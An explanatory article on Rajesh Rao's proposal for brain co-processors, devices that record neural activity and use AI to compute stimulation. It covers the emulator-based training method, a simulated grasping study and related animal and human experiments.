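# Rajesh P. N. Rao's brain co-processors: AI systems coupled to the brain

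## What a brain co-processor is and what Rao wants it for

A brain co-processor is a device that records brain activity, processes it with a computer program, and sends the result to the nervous system as stimulation, to a machine, or both. The name comes from computing, where a co-processor is a second chip that takes over part of the main processor's work. Rajesh P. N. Rao, a computational neuroscience and artificial intelligence (AI) researcher at the University of Washington, proposed the idea after writing a textbook on brain-computer interfaces. In 2014, he and his colleagues reported the first direct interface between two human brains, in which one person's imagined hand movement made another person's hand hit a touchpad.

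Rao set out the proposal three times, more broadly each time. Rao's *Towards Neural Co-Processors for the Brain* (2018), a November preprint, dealt mainly with repairing damaged connections and ended with a short list of other uses. The journal version, Rao's *Towards neural co-processors for the brain* (2019), appeared in *Current Opinion in Neurobiology* in April and added examples on mood, artificial senses and internet access, and a discussion of possible obstacles. Rao's *Brain Co-Processors* (2021), a much longer preprint first posted in December 2020, gave the general definition and discussed commercial uses and ethics. He wrote it for Thakor's *Handbook of Neuroengineering* (2023), which he expected to appear in 2021 but which Springer published in February 2023. The university's patent application, Rao and Fetz's *Neural Co-processor For Restoration And Augmentation Of Brain Function*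 (2019), goes back to a provisional filing of July 2016, before any of these papers.

### Reading from the brain and writing to it

Nerve cells signal to one another with spikes, electrical pulses lasting about a thousandth of a second. Fine wires in the brain tissue, called microelectrodes, can record the spikes of single cells and the slower combined voltage of the cells nearby. Electrocorticography (ECoG) uses a sheet of electrodes laid on the brain's surface and gives a coarser picture. Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp and needs no surgery, but the signal is poor because the sensors are far from the cells. Other methods measure activity with light or infer it from changes in blood flow.

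Writing to the brain means making cells fire or keeping them from firing. Implanted electrodes can do this with small currents. Magnetic pulses and focused ultrasound can do it from outside the skull, but less precisely. In optogenetics, researchers genetically alter cells so that they respond to light.

Decoding is working out from recorded activity what a person intends or perceives. Many interfaces that control a cursor or a robotic arm decode with a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating something hidden from noisy measurements. Let $x_t$ stand for the position, velocity and acceleration of the intended hand movement at time $t$, and $y_t$ for the recorded neural activity. The filter assumes that

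$$y_t = Bx_t + m_t, \qquad x_t = Ax_{t-1} + n_t,$$

where $m_t$ and $n_t$ are random noise. The matrix $B$ describes how a movement shows up in the neural activity, and $A$ describes how the movement carries on from one moment to the next. From all the activity recorded so far, the filter computes its best estimate of $x_t$, and the estimate drives the arm. A device that reads brain signals in this way to control something outside the brain is a brain-computer interface (BCI).

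Encoding, the reverse of decoding, turns information into patterns of stimulation. A cochlear implant, for example, encodes sound as stimulation of the auditory nerve. Rao uses the term "computer-brain interface" for a device that only encodes.

Stimulation can be open-loop or closed-loop. An open-loop stimulator delivers its pulses regardless of what the brain is doing, as most deep brain stimulators for Parkinson's disease did when Rao wrote. A closed-loop system, as Santacruz, Johnson and colleagues (2017) describe it, records the patient's neural state in real time and adjusts the stimulation accordingly. This is difficult, partly because the pulses are large and distort the recording.

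Engineers also use "closed loop" in a looser sense. *Neural co-processors for the brain*, a lay summary from the Center for Neurotechnology in Seattle, which Rao co-directed, gives the example of a prosthetic hand that its user moves by thought and that sends back signals about how hot a coffee cup is and how tightly the fingers grip it. The loop runs through the hand and the user, but the part of the system that stimulates the brain may still not respond to brain activity. Much of Rao's argument depends on this limitation.

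The proposal also relies on artificial neural networks and Hebbian plasticity. An artificial neural network is a program built from layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, and passes the total through a nonlinear function to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the error in the network's output. Hebbian plasticity is the strengthening of connections from one group of neurons to another in a living brain when the first group repeatedly fires just before the second. A device could exploit this by stimulating site B a few milliseconds after each spike at site A, so that the neurons fire as if A were driving B.

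### What is wrong with separate decoding and encoding

Rao's clearest example is a visual prosthesis for blind people. In the traditional design, a camera takes an image and a computer averages the grey levels in each region. The computer then delivers stimulation pulses to the visual cortex, setting their frequency or strength in proportion to that average. The system does not measure what the visual cortex is doing when the pulses arrive.

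The cortex is always active, though, and a pulse adds to whatever activity is already under way. Rao argues that identical stimulation can therefore affect the same cells differently from one moment to the next, so the user may perceive different things when the camera records the same scene. He thinks this is likely one reason such prostheses have had mixed results, and he sees the same limitation in artificial touch. He is right to say only "likely", because he cites no experiment that separates this cause from other candidates, such as too few electrodes or a poor code for brightness.

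His remedy is to give the program brain recordings as well as the camera image. The recordings would come from the stimulated region, its neighbours, and other areas that bear on perception, such as higher visual areas and the motor areas that send predictions to the senses. The program would compute the pulses from all of these inputs, and the user's reports of what they saw would be used to tune it.

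Before 2018, researchers had built several interfaces that both read from and write to the brain, to control a prosthetic hand, move paralysed limbs, improve memory or strengthen connections in the brain. Rao objects that they treated decoding and encoding as separate processes. In the prosthetic hand, for example, one algorithm turned motor signals into movement and another turned touch into pulses, but the two had no common target. He wants a single cost function, a measure of error that training tries to minimise. If the task is reaching for a cup, it could be the distance between the hand and the cup. He also wants co-adaptation, in which the device and the brain each adjust to changes in the other. A brain will adapt to any implant, so a device with fixed settings may gradually become less suited to it.

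Rao tends to treat the two complaints as one, but neither implies the other. An encoder could take full account of the activity around its electrodes while sharing nothing with the decoder. His own sketch of a co-processor for a prosthetic hand allows different methods for decoding and encoding, so long as the encoder receives recordings from the sensory areas. Monkeys and at least one paralysed person have also done simple tasks with a separately built decoder and encoder, so separation does not make an interface useless. Rao's argument is better read as a claim about reliability, and about what happens as the task gets harder and the electrodes more numerous. *Neural Co-Processors for Restoring Brain Function* (Bryan, Jiang and Rao, 2022) later describes the difficulty as the engineering problem of finding the best stimulation as a function of ongoing activity, for different people and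 different aims.

### Rao's definition and its two levels

In the handbook chapter, Rao defines a brain co-processor as a device that uses AI to turn neural activity, external inputs, or both into stimulation patterns, control signals for machines, or both.

The inputs may include any of the recordings described above. They may also come from infrared or ultrasonic sensors, the internet, locally stored data, something the user types, or another person's nervous system. As output, the device may stimulate one or more regions of the nervous system with electricity, light, magnetic fields or ultrasound. It may also send a command to a robot or computer, a query to a search engine, or a message to another brain.

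This definition is very wide, and the word "AI" does little to narrow it. Rao accepts simple rules drawn from medical knowledge and even an identity mapping, in which each recorded spike triggers one pulse, though he puts "AI" in quotation marks when describing an experiment of that kind. Elsewhere in the chapter he counts a BCI that only decodes as the simplest variety of co-processor, which is hard to reconcile with his statement that co-processors combine decoding and encoding in a single system. Evidence that a brain co-processor works, in Rao's sense, can therefore come from a device that contains nothing that learns.

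Rao uses "neural co-processor" for the narrower and more ambitious kind of brain co-processor, whose AI consists of trained artificial neural networks. One network maps recorded brain activity to stimulation. Another predicts the behaviour that a given stimulation will produce, and helps to train the first. The networks are supposed to handle many electrodes at once and to adapt along with the brain towards a shared goal. Rao means this kind when he writes that co-processors could overcome the limits of earlier interfaces. In 2019 he stated that nobody had yet validated one in animals or people.

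Researchers at the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore have since adopted the broad term, announcing a "Brain Co-Processors" project in January 2023. itihaasa Research and Digital's *Brain Co-Processors* (2024), an account of the project's early stages, describes a chip that would do the computation a damaged part of the brain can no longer do. Rao held a visiting chair paid for by the project's funder, the Pratiksha Trust, and commented on the proposal. itihaasa Research and Digital's *Brain Co-Processors* (2026) sets out the current ten-year plan to restore reaching and grasping after the most common type of stroke. The plan begins without implants and gives patients feedback through sight, sound and touch as well as through stimulation.

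### Medical uses

Rao's most fully developed example is movement. Suppose a stroke has destroyed tissue between the brain areas where a person forms the intention to reach and the areas of motor cortex that carry out the movement, but spared both. The co-processor would record the intention on one side of the damage, compute a pattern of stimulation, and deliver it on the other side. For a spinal cord injury, it would stimulate the cord below the damage. A camera could measure how far the hand ended up from its target, and that error would guide the next round of training.

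Rao hopes such a bridge might sometimes be temporary. Each use pairs activity in the intention areas with activity in the motor areas, which is the condition for Hebbian plasticity, so the brain's own pathway might strengthen until doctors could remove the device. The 2018 and 2019 papers state without qualification that the network promotes this rewiring. The handbook chapter says the network "can be expected to" do so, which better reflects what was known. Hebbian plasticity also strengthens connections that already exist, and a severe injury may leave few of them.

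A co-processor for sensation would work like the state-aware visual prosthesis, and could use a microphone instead of a camera for hearing. For mood, a clinician would stimulate areas that regulate emotion and record the effect with a questionnaire. The system would learn from these data which stimulation tends to lead to which mood, and could then steer a patient away from depression or stress. Training for mood would probably be harder than training for movement, because a questionnaire is much slower and less precise than a camera tracking a hand.

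The remaining medical uses are more speculative. A co-processor might carry signals from one memory area to another to restore access to lost memories, or help people with post-traumatic stress disorder unlearn traumatic ones. Rao also mentions unlearning the habits of addiction and obsessive-compulsive disorder, and "retraining" the brain in schizophrenia. He does not explain what error signal would train a device to do any of the unlearning.

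### Uses outside medicine

Because the inputs can come from any source, the same design could in principle give healthy people new abilities. In Rao's scheme for internet access, the brain would send a request through the device's output channel, and the device would return the answer as stimulation that takes current brain activity into account. The user would have to learn what the stimulation patterns meant, much as children learn to read. The chapter then lists many possible applications.

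| Use | What the co-processor would do | Obstacle Rao names |
|---|---|---|
| Physical strength | Drive exoskeletons, robotic arms or powered armour, for example in firefighting or nuclear inspection | None |
| Added senses | Turn infrared, ultrasonic or laser readings into stimulation | None |
| Education | Track attention, pace lessons, speed up learning through plasticity, pass on skills from an expert's brain, replace examinations | None |
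| Virtual reality and games | Add smell, taste, touch, hunger, heat and pain | Science must first learn much more about how the brain produces these sensations |
| Entertainment | Adapt content to the viewer's brain activity | None |
| Telepresence | Let a person see and feel through a distant robot | None |
| Lie detection and identification | Improve on existing methods that use EEG and brain scans | Existing methods are too inaccurate for courts and police; ethical issues remain |
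| Neuromarketing | Track and predict a person's interest in products | "Currently not feasible" |

Neuromarketing is the only entry that Rao calls infeasible at present. This is strange, because predicting from brain signals whether someone likes a product looks much easier than moving an expert's skill into a novice's head, which he lists without any such warning. A blank in the last column therefore doesn't mean that a use is near. Rao wrote in the same chapter that the great majority of co-processors were still in laboratory testing, apart from a few medical devices such as deep brain stimulators and an implant that detects and interrupts epileptic seizures. He thought applications might start to reach the market "within the next few decades, if not sooner".

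## How the device would learn, and its test in simulation

Engineers usually train an artificial neural network on examples paired with the correct output. Nobody can supply such examples for the co-processor network (CPN), which turns recorded brain activity into stimulation. A therapist can choose the spot a stroke patient's hand should reach, and a camera can measure how far from it the hand ended up, but neither the target nor the distance shows which pulses, on which electrodes, would have moved the hand there.

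The standard training algorithm, backpropagation, does not solve this by itself. It works backwards from the error at the output, layer by layer, calculating how the error would change if each weight changed slightly. This requires the strength of every connection along the way. The path between the electrodes and the hand runs through motor cortex, spinal cord and muscle, where nobody can measure those strengths, so the calculation cannot get back to the CPN.

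### Training through an emulator

Rao's solution is to build an emulator network (EN), an artificial stand-in for the living part of the route that predicts what behaviour a given stimulation will produce. Experimenters first apply many different stimulation patterns and measure the movements that follow. Backpropagation then adjusts the EN's weights to minimise $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i (b_i - v_i^{EN})^2$, where $b_i$ is the $i$-th component of the measured movement and $v_i^{EN}$ is the EN's prediction of it. The measured movements provide the correct answers needed for this training.

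The engineers then freeze the EN and attach it to the output of the CPN. When the patient intends to reach for a target, the CPN converts the recorded activity into a stimulation pattern, and the EN predicts the resulting movement. In the handbook chapter, Rao gives the cost function for this stage as

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \left(Z_i^{target} - v_i^{EN}\right)^2,$$

where $Z^{target}$ is the intended movement. Backpropagation carries the error back through the EN and on into the CPN, but changes only the CPN's weights. If the EN's weights could change too, training might reduce the error simply by making the EN predict the target whatever the stimulation.

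A toy case with one weight in each network shows the arithmetic. Let the recorded activity be 1 and the CPN's weight 0.5, so that the stimulation is 0.5. Let the EN multiply stimulation by 2, which gives a predicted movement of 1.0. If the target is 1.6, then $E = \tfrac{1}{2}(1.6 - 1.0)^2 = 0.18$. The gradient, which is the rate at which $E$ changes with the CPN's weight, is

$$\frac{dE}{dw} = -(1.6 - 1.0) \times 2 \times 1 = -1.2.$$

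The negative sign means a larger weight would reduce the error. With a step size of 0.1, the weight rises by 0.12 to 0.62, the predicted movement becomes 1.24, and $E$ falls to about 0.065. Further steps bring the weight to 0.8, where the EN predicts 1.6 and training stops.

If the patient's nervous system actually multiplies stimulation by 1.5, a weight of 0.8 moves the hand only 1.2, a quarter short of the target, even though $E$ is zero. More training of the CPN would not help, because $E$ depends on the predicted movement, not the real one. The engineers would have to measure the real movement and retrain the EN. Further training would then bring the CPN's weight to about 1.07. The faulty EN still helped, because its first correction increased the hand's movement from 0.75 to 0.93. If the EN had predicted the effect in the wrong direction, every step would have made the movement worse.

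### Known answers and rewards

Sometimes the EN is unnecessary. To stop a seizure, a device might only need to deliver one fixed pattern at the right moment, so the CPN can learn from recordings with the seizures marked. The EN is also unnecessary if researchers understand a region well enough to work out the right stimulation, or have recordings from both sides of the injured area that were made before the injury. Rao expects such cases to be rare, because people get implants after the damage and hardly anyone has recordings of their healthy brain.

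Rao also describes a version in which the CPN learns from rewards and penalties, a method called reinforcement learning. A designer could set the device's goal by assigning rewards to desirable movements or patterns of brain activity, or the device could record the brain's own reward signals, such as dopamine. The algorithm looks for the stimulation that brings the most reward over time, so it can credit an early pulse for a good result that comes later. Learning by trial and error would take a lot of stimulation, so he proposes using the EN as a simulator, where the CPN would do most of its practice without stimulating the brain.

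Rueckauer and van Gerven (2023), in *An in-silico framework for modeling optimal control of neural systems*, compared these kinds of training on a much simpler problem. They taught an artificial network to bring a drifting particle to rest, damaged the network, and trained a second one to act as its prosthesis. Both direct minimisation of an error and reinforcement learning restored performance, but reinforcement learning was less reliable and needed much more time and data. Direct minimisation was efficient because they could differentiate through every part of their simulation. An EN is an attempt to make this possible with a brain, whose equations nobody knows.

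### The obstacles Rao admits

Rao acknowledges that making an EN accurate enough may be hard. Training it requires many examples of stimulation and its effects, but excessive stimulation may damage neural circuits. He also expects the brain to change as it adapts to the device, so both networks would need to be updated regularly with new data.

Rao suggests several ways to reduce the work of training the EN. Researchers could record natural activity during movement and train the EN on that, assuming that good stimulation resembles natural activity. This is risky, because activity that accompanies a movement does not always cause it. They could also build the EN in pieces, starting with how muscles move the limb and working back towards the brain, or begin with a network trained on data from other people.

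Rao's hope that doctors might eventually remove the device also depends on the brain changing. Earlier methods of inducing plasticity paired one recording site with one stimulation site. A CPN would pair whole patterns of activity across many electrodes and choose the pairings to reduce errors in behaviour.

Training the CPN well does not guarantee that the brain will take over its work. Hebbian plasticity strengthens whatever the device repeatedly pairs, including the poor pairings of an untrained CPN. A CPN can also learn a complex nonlinear function that the surviving connections may not be able to reproduce. Even if the brain does begin to take over, the same stimulation would start to have a different effect as the natural pathway recovers, and the EN would become outdated.

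### A simulated brain that grasps

In 2023, Bryan and colleagues reported the first demonstration of a neural co-processor, in a computer simulation. Their substitute for the brain was an artificial network that Michaels and colleagues had fitted to data from monkeys grasping objects. It has three areas of 100 units each. The first, AIP, receives visual information about the object's shape and connects to a premotor area, F5, which connects to the primary motor cortex, M1. The output of M1 gives the velocities of muscles in the shoulder, arm and hand. The data came from 502 grasps of 42 kinds of object, and the researchers held back a fifth for testing.

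They made the simulated brain hard to read and hard to control, as a real one would be. Each of 20 simulated electrodes per area recorded a weighted average of nearby units. The CPN set 16 stimulation parameters, $\theta_t$, whose effect followed the equations

$$\alpha_t = 0.7\,\alpha_{t-1} + \theta_{t-1}, \qquad s_t = C\alpha_t.$$

The factor 0.7 makes each pulse fade gradually, and the matrix $C$ spreads it over neighbouring units in M1. The result, $s_t$, is added to each unit's input. A brief disturbance could still affect the muscles dozens of time steps later, so the CPN and EN both used LSTM units, which can retain information over many steps. Simpler ENs could not capture these lasting effects well enough to train the CPN.

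The researchers simulated three kinds of stroke by silencing half of AIP, silencing half of M1, or cutting every connection between F5 and M1. In some runs, they let the simulated brain keep learning while the co-processor trained, to represent co-adaptation.

### Why accurate prediction was not enough

Bryan and colleagues found that an EN could predict the effects of stimulation very accurately, even when the stimulation was random, and still make the CPN's training unstable. Training the CPN requires the EN to predict not only the output for a given stimulation, but also how that output would change if the stimulation changed a little.

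In the toy case, if experimenters only ever delivered a stimulation of 0.5, an EN that always output 1.0 would fit their data perfectly, but its slope would be zero, so it would give the CPN no correction. With 16 parameters changing over time, there are far more ways for an EN to fit the examples and get the slopes wrong. Bryan and colleagues offer this kind of overfitting as a hypothesis and did not prove it.

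Their remedy was to choose the EN's training examples more carefully:

| Source of the stimulation | Share of the EN's training data |
|---|---|
| The current CPN | 10% |
| Copies of the current CPN with random changes to their weights | 60% |
| Random stimulation | 30% |

The altered copies provide examples of what happens when the CPN changes slightly, which the EN needs to produce useful slopes. Training became slower and unstable when the researchers replaced these copies with more random stimulation, and performance did not improve at all when they left out the random stimulation instead.

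An EN trained this way is accurate only near the current CPN, so the researchers kept replacing it. They built a new one whenever its predictions became too poor or the CPN stopped improving, and at the latest after 100 rounds of CPN training. Each new EN needs fresh examples, which Rao says are scarce in patients. Nine-tenths of the stimulation in these examples comes from random patterns or deliberately altered CPNs.

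### How much function came back

Bryan and colleagues measured recovery on a scale where 0% means no better than the damaged network and 100% means as good as the healthy one. They summarise their results as 75–90% recovery. The results on the held-back grasps are more mixed:

| Simulated damage | Brain fixed | Brain also learning |
|---|---|---|
| Half of AIP silenced | 14% | 76% |
| Half of M1 silenced | 76% | 81% |
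| F5 cut off from M1 | 90% | 90% |
| F5 cut off from M1, with drifting sensors | Not tested | 89% |

The 14% shows a basic limit of the approach, which is that a co-processor can pass on only what it can record. Damage to AIP had destroyed much of the information about the object's shape. In the run that reached 76%, the simulated brain could have recovered almost completely without the device, so that figure is not evidence that the device helped. The authors say they included this run only to show that the co-processor could cope with a changing brain.

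Cutting F5 off from M1 is the fairest test, because F5 still has the information about the object's shape and M1 can still control the muscles. Rao designed the device for this situation, and the device worked best in it. In another experiment, the researchers let the brain recover from the same cut before they switched the co-processor on. The brain learned to use a single grasp for every object, and the co-processor then reduced the remaining error by about a fifth.

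In that experiment, the all-purpose grasp alone amounted to about 84% recovery, calculated from the reported losses, and the co-processor raised this to about 87%. A score in the eighties can therefore describe a hand that closes the same way on every object, so the researchers also measured how much the grasps differed between objects. After the cut, the co-processor eventually restored this variation to the healthy level, but far more slowly than it restored the reach.

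The co-processor took about 93,000 rounds of training to reach 85% recovery after the cut, and 282,000 when the sensors drifted. These rounds do not convert directly into hours of rehabilitation because they are not patient trials. The paper nevertheless describes data efficiency as an unsolved problem. The co-processor improved quickly at first but needed orders of magnitude more examples to reach its best performance. Early in training, its stimulation made movement worse than the damage alone had.

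### What the simulation leaves open

The simulated brain was an artificial neural network, and stimulation acted on it by simple addition. Such a system may be much easier for an emulator network (EN) to imitate than living tissue. The simulated brain learned by backpropagation from the correct muscle velocities, a calculation that nobody can carry out in a real brain. The simulation contained no Hebbian plasticity, so it did not test whether a patient could ever do without the device. Bryan and colleagues write that their results are not evidence that the method would immediately restore fine control of grasping in a stroke patient.

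They also used only supervised learning, with the correct muscle velocities as the target, and left reinforcement learning for later. Pan, Schrum and colleagues (2024), in *Coprocessor Actor Critic*, used reinforcement learning with the same kind of cortical model attached to a simulated arm. In a simulator, without the patient, their program first learns which movements are worth making. It then uses the patient's time only to learn which stimulation produces which movement. Because a damaged brain cannot make every movement, the program keeps updating its estimate of which ones are achievable. It learned a better strategy from fewer interactions than the standard reinforcement-learning methods they compared it with. This result is also from simulation, though Humaidan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A first realization of reinforcement learning-based closed-loop EEG-TMS*, have since applied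 reinforcement learning to magnetic stimulation guided by scalp recordings.

For living brains, Bryan and colleagues propose an easier target than muscle movements. Some patterns of brain activity, such as groups of neurons firing together, appear to go along with better dexterity after a stroke. The EN could learn to predict a simple measure of that activity, and the CPN could learn to increase it. This would take less data and might help with many movements. It would work only if the activity causes the dexterity and does not merely accompany it. Bryan and colleagues suggest that a co-processor could help test this.

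### Emulators fitted to real brains

Rao's group has since worked on making the emulator easier to train. *Temporal Basis Function Models for Closed-Loop Neural Stimulation* (Bryan, Schwock and colleagues, 2025) uses recordings from 40 sessions of earlier experiments that stimulated the cortex of two monkeys with light. Its model takes 20 milliseconds of brain activity and forecasts the next 164, including the response to the stimulation. Each forecast is a sum of about a dozen standard curves, weighted according to the activity just recorded.

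The model trained in under five minutes on less than 20 minutes of data. An LSTM-based model, the type of network the grasping simulation had used, took more than 11 hours to train and predicted less accurately. On later trials from the same session, the new model accounted for 46% of the variation in brain activity on average, and for 79% over the first 40 milliseconds. The response to stimulation depended measurably on the brain's prior state in 97.4% of recording channels, which supports Rao's case for taking that state into account.

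Bryan, Muir and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Neural Stimulation Response Modeling Through Meta-Learning and Pretraining*, found that with 1,000 stimulation trials the model was almost useless in 16 of the 40 sessions, which was not apparent from its average performance. When they first trained it on other sessions to adapt from few examples, that number fell to one. The pretrained model did about as well with 1,000 trials as the original did with 5,000. Pretraining on one monkey also helped with the other. Adapting the model took 13 minutes instead of three, which cancels most of the time saved on collecting data, so the main benefit is less stimulation of the brain.

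This is real progress on the shortage of training data, one of the challenges Rao listed, but it addresses a smaller problem than the one he set. The models forecast brain activity, not behaviour, and the monkeys were watching cartoons rather than reaching for anything. The location and strength of the stimulation were fixed within each session, so a controller built on such a model could choose only when to stimulate. The 2025 paper tested such controllers in simulation, but neither study used one to stimulate a live animal. Another group has gone further with a different design. UCSB's *AI Closed the Loop on a Vision Implant* describes how researchers used deep learning to adapt stimulation to the cortical responses of one blind participant.

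## What experiments on animals and people show

Researchers had connected living brains to stimulators for decades before Rao proposed the neural co-processor. In the handbook chapter, Rao reviews many of these experiments and counts them as brain co-processors. Nearly all used a rule the experimenters had fixed in advance, so they are weak evidence that a device can learn what to send, though they are good evidence that an artificial connection can carry a useful signal.

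### Moving paralysed limbs

In 2008, Moritz, Perlmutter and Fetz connected single cells in the motor cortex of two monkeys to the monkeys' own wrist muscles. They first trained each monkey to move a cursor by changing the firing rate of one cell. They then temporarily paralysed the wrist and let the same cell control the current to its muscles. If $r$ is the firing rate in spikes per second, the currents in milliamperes were

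$$F = 0.8\,(r - 24), \qquad E = 0.6\,(12 - r),$$

where $F$ went to the flexors, which bend the wrist, and $E$ to the extensors, which straighten it. A negative result meant no current, and the maximum was 10 milliamperes. A rate of 30 therefore gave the flexors 4.8 milliamperes, and they reached the maximum at a rate of 36.5. A silent cell gave the extensors 7.2. Between 12 and 24, neither set of muscles received any current. Both monkeys learned to reach five targets this way, but only the monkeys learned anything. The formula did not adapt to them.

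Other groups extended the approach to people, to the spinal cord and to artificial touch. Rao gives these examples:

| Subject and year | What the device did | Result | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monkeys, 2011 | Moved a cursor and signalled texture by stimulating the brain's touch area | Monkeys picked the rewarded object within about a second | The signal distinguished only rewarded from unrewarded objects |
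| Paralysed monkeys, 2016 | Stimulated the spinal cord in time with intended steps | The impaired leg bent and straightened correctly during walking | Two commands only |
| Man with paralysed arms and legs, 2016 | Stimulated forearm muscles | Six wrist and hand movements | No movements beyond those six |
| Another person with paralysed arms and legs, 2017 | Stimulated arm muscles | 80–100% accuracy in reaching targets; the person also drank from a mug of coffee | Only the strength of fixed patterns varied |
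| Paralysed person, 2017 | Moved a robotic hand and signalled its force through the touch area | More success in matching a required force than with vision alone | Two levels of force, gentle and firm |

Stimulated muscles tire, so the method is impractical for all-day use. Rao prefers to stimulate the spinal cord, whose circuits already coordinate groups of muscles.

In the 2011 touch experiment, each pulse also hid the brain's activity for 5 to 10 milliseconds, a problem for any device that records and stimulates at once. The researchers therefore alternated 50 milliseconds of recording with 50 milliseconds of stimulation, which was good enough for moving a cursor. The interruptions would be a more serious problem for a co-processor that is supposed to fit each pulse to the activity around the electrode, because it depends on those recordings.

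### Strengthening connections in the brain

Rao's hope that doctors could eventually remove a co-processor rests largely on a 2006 experiment. Jackson, Mavoori and Fetz fixed a small device called the Neurochip to monkeys' heads and left it running for two days while the animals moved about and slept. Whenever a cell fired at one site in the motor cortex, the device stimulated another site a few milliseconds later.

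Before the two days, stimulating each site turned the wrist in a different direction. Afterwards, stimulating the recording site turned the wrist in a direction closer to the one produced by the stimulated site. Moorjani (2016), in *Miniaturized Technologies for Enhancement of Motor Plasticity*, adds that a nearby control site did not change and that the effect lasted up to ten days. Hebbian plasticity predicts this result. The monkeys were healthy and the change did not help them do anything, so the experiment showed only that a device can alter a connection, which is part of what a stroke patient would need.

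Guggenmos, Nudo and colleagues came closer to treatment in 2013. They injured the primary motor cortex of rats, then recorded from the premotor cortex and stimulated the somatosensory cortex, which handles touch, 7.5 milliseconds after each spike. The rats became better at reaching for food and grasping it. Moorjani describes two comparison groups, rats that received stimulation unrelated to their spikes and rats that had no device. The rats with spike-triggered stimulation did better than those with unrelated stimulation. Both of those groups had implants and received pulses, so the benefit seems to have come from the timing.

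Timing also mattered in monkeys with symptoms of Parkinson's disease. Moorjani cites a study in which stimulation triggered by spikes relieved their difficulty in moving better than continuous stimulation did. In both studies, the experimenters chose the sites and the triggering rule, and the device did not adjust either in response to the animal's behaviour.

Progress towards treating patients has been slow. In *Personalized strategies of neurostimulation*, Carè, Chiappalone and Cota (2024) wrote that activity-dependent stimulation, the method Guggenmos used, had been tried only in rodents. This can only be true of its use for repairing injuries, since the Neurochip experiments used such stimulation in monkeys.

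### Memory, and a success with a side effect

Berger, Deadwyler and colleagues built a device for the hippocampus, a part of the brain important for forming memories. They recorded from two of its areas, CA3 and CA1, while animals did a memory task. They then used the recordings from trials the animals got right to fit a mathematical model that predicted the spikes in CA1 from those in CA3. Later, the device recorded CA3, predicted the spikes that CA1 should produce, and stimulated CA1 to match.

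In four monkeys, this improved performance on the harder trials, which had more distracting objects or a longer wait. It is one of the few early examples in which the device learned its mapping from data and the mapping covered many cells at once. But the training data came from a brain that was working properly, and someone with Alzheimer's disease will rarely have such recordings. The emulator network is supposed to fill this gap.

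In a more troubling experiment from the 1960s, José Delgado built an implant that communicated with a computer by radio. The computer monitored an animal's amygdala, a region involved in emotion, for spindles, which are short bursts of fast waves. Each time it detected one, it stimulated a brain area where stimulation acts as a punishment. After six days, the spindles had fallen to 1% of their normal level, and the animal had become quiet and withdrawn.

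Delgado's device worked almost perfectly by the measure he had chosen, but that measure did not include the change in the animal's behaviour. A trained co-processor could go wrong in the same way, because training reduces whatever the cost function measures, regardless of other effects. Attempts to treat depression and other disorders in people with Delgado's approach gave inconsistent results, though Rao credits the approach with inspiring the implant that detects and interrupts seizures.

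### Signals between two brains

Rao's best-known experiments connected the brains of different people. In the 2014 study, a sender watched a video game in which a rocket was heading for a city, but had no controls to fire at it. Instead, the sender imagined moving a hand, which weakens a rhythm of 8 to 12 cycles per second over the motor cortex. A computer detected this change through EEG, and a magnetic coil then stimulated the receiver's motor cortex. The receiver's hand jerked upwards and hit a touchpad, which fired at the rocket.

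Two of the three pairs could play the game this way, but the third could not because the computer had trouble telling the sender's signals apart. Rao reports that about 4 to 13 bits passed between the brains in each block of trials with the connection on, and none with it off. A bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely. The rate was less than one bit per second.

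In the 2019 BrainNet study, Jiang, Rao and colleagues tested five groups of three connected people. Two senders decided whether a block in a simplified game of Tetris should rotate. They answered by looking at flickering lights, which produce a matching rhythm in the visual cortex. Magnetic pulses conveyed the answers to a receiver, who perceived the pulses as flashes of light and used EEG to rotate the block or leave it alone. The senders saw the result and could send a correction.

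The researchers also made one sender unreliable by adding errors to that person's answers. Over several trials, the receivers learned to follow the other sender by comparing the signals with what happened in the game, as people do with any other source of advice. Rao calls this a rudimentary social network of brains. It is impressive that the whole chain worked, but the receivers could have learned the same thing if two lamps had delivered the signals.

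These experiments transmitted decisions in a code agreed on beforehand. The EEG system only had to tell one signal from another, not find out what the sender was thinking about the rocket or the Tetris block. The receiver got a twitch or a flash, which meant "fire" or "rotate" only because the experimenters had given it that meaning. In the 2014 game, the receiver's hand would have moved even if the receiver had known nothing about the rocket. Sending a thought would require reading its content from one brain and producing a thought with the same content in another. None of these studies attempted that, and a faster connection of the same kind would only carry more yes-or-no answers.

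### Faster decoding

Reading from the brain has improved a great deal since Rao wrote the handbook chapter. The best rates he could cite for a person with implanted electrodes were 3.7 bits per second and 39.2 correct characters per minute. He called this an order of magnitude slower than typing, at 150 to 200 characters per minute, but by his own figures it was about four to five times slower.

Willett, Avansino and colleagues (*High-performance brain-to-text communication via handwriting*, 2021) enabled a paralysed man to write 90 characters per minute by imagining that he was writing by hand. Willett, Kunz and colleagues (*A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis*, 2023) decoded attempted speech at 62 words per minute, faster than Rao's figure for typing, but got about one word in four wrong with a vocabulary of 125,000 words. Card and colleagues (*An Accurate and Rapidly Calibrating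 Speech Neuroprosthesis*, 2024) reduced the errors to about one word in forty, at roughly half the speed.

These results make the input side of a co-processor more plausible, but they do not test the output side, because the devices send nothing back into the brain. Bryan and colleagues wrote in 2026 that models of stimulation lag behind decoding, partly because data on the brain's responses to stimulation are harder to collect. Each example for a stimulation model requires another pulse, while a decoder can gather examples whenever its user tries to speak.

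### Tests closer to the full design

In a few experiments, a program has learned to choose the stimulation. *A Tensor-Product-Kernel Framework for Multiscale Neural Activity Decoding and Control* (2014) describes an attempt to reproduce touch. The researchers stimulated the thalamus, which relays signals from the skin to the cortex, in random patterns for 300 seconds and recorded the responses in the cortex. They used these recordings to train a controller to infer which stimulation had produced a given response. They then gave the controller 60 seconds of responses to real touch, and it calculated the pulses that should reproduce them. It did this in advance, so it could not adjust the pulses to what the brain was doing when they arrived.

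Tafazoli and colleagues closed that loop in *Learning to control the brain through adaptive closed-loop patterned stimulation*, a March 2020 preprint published later that year in the *Journal of Neural Engineering*. Their system stimulated several sites in the visual cortex of mice at once, compared the response with a target pattern of activity, and changed the stimulation to reduce the difference. Rao cites this as a proof of concept for a co-processor network (CPN) working alone. It needed no emulator because the target was a pattern of brain activity, not a movement or a perception.

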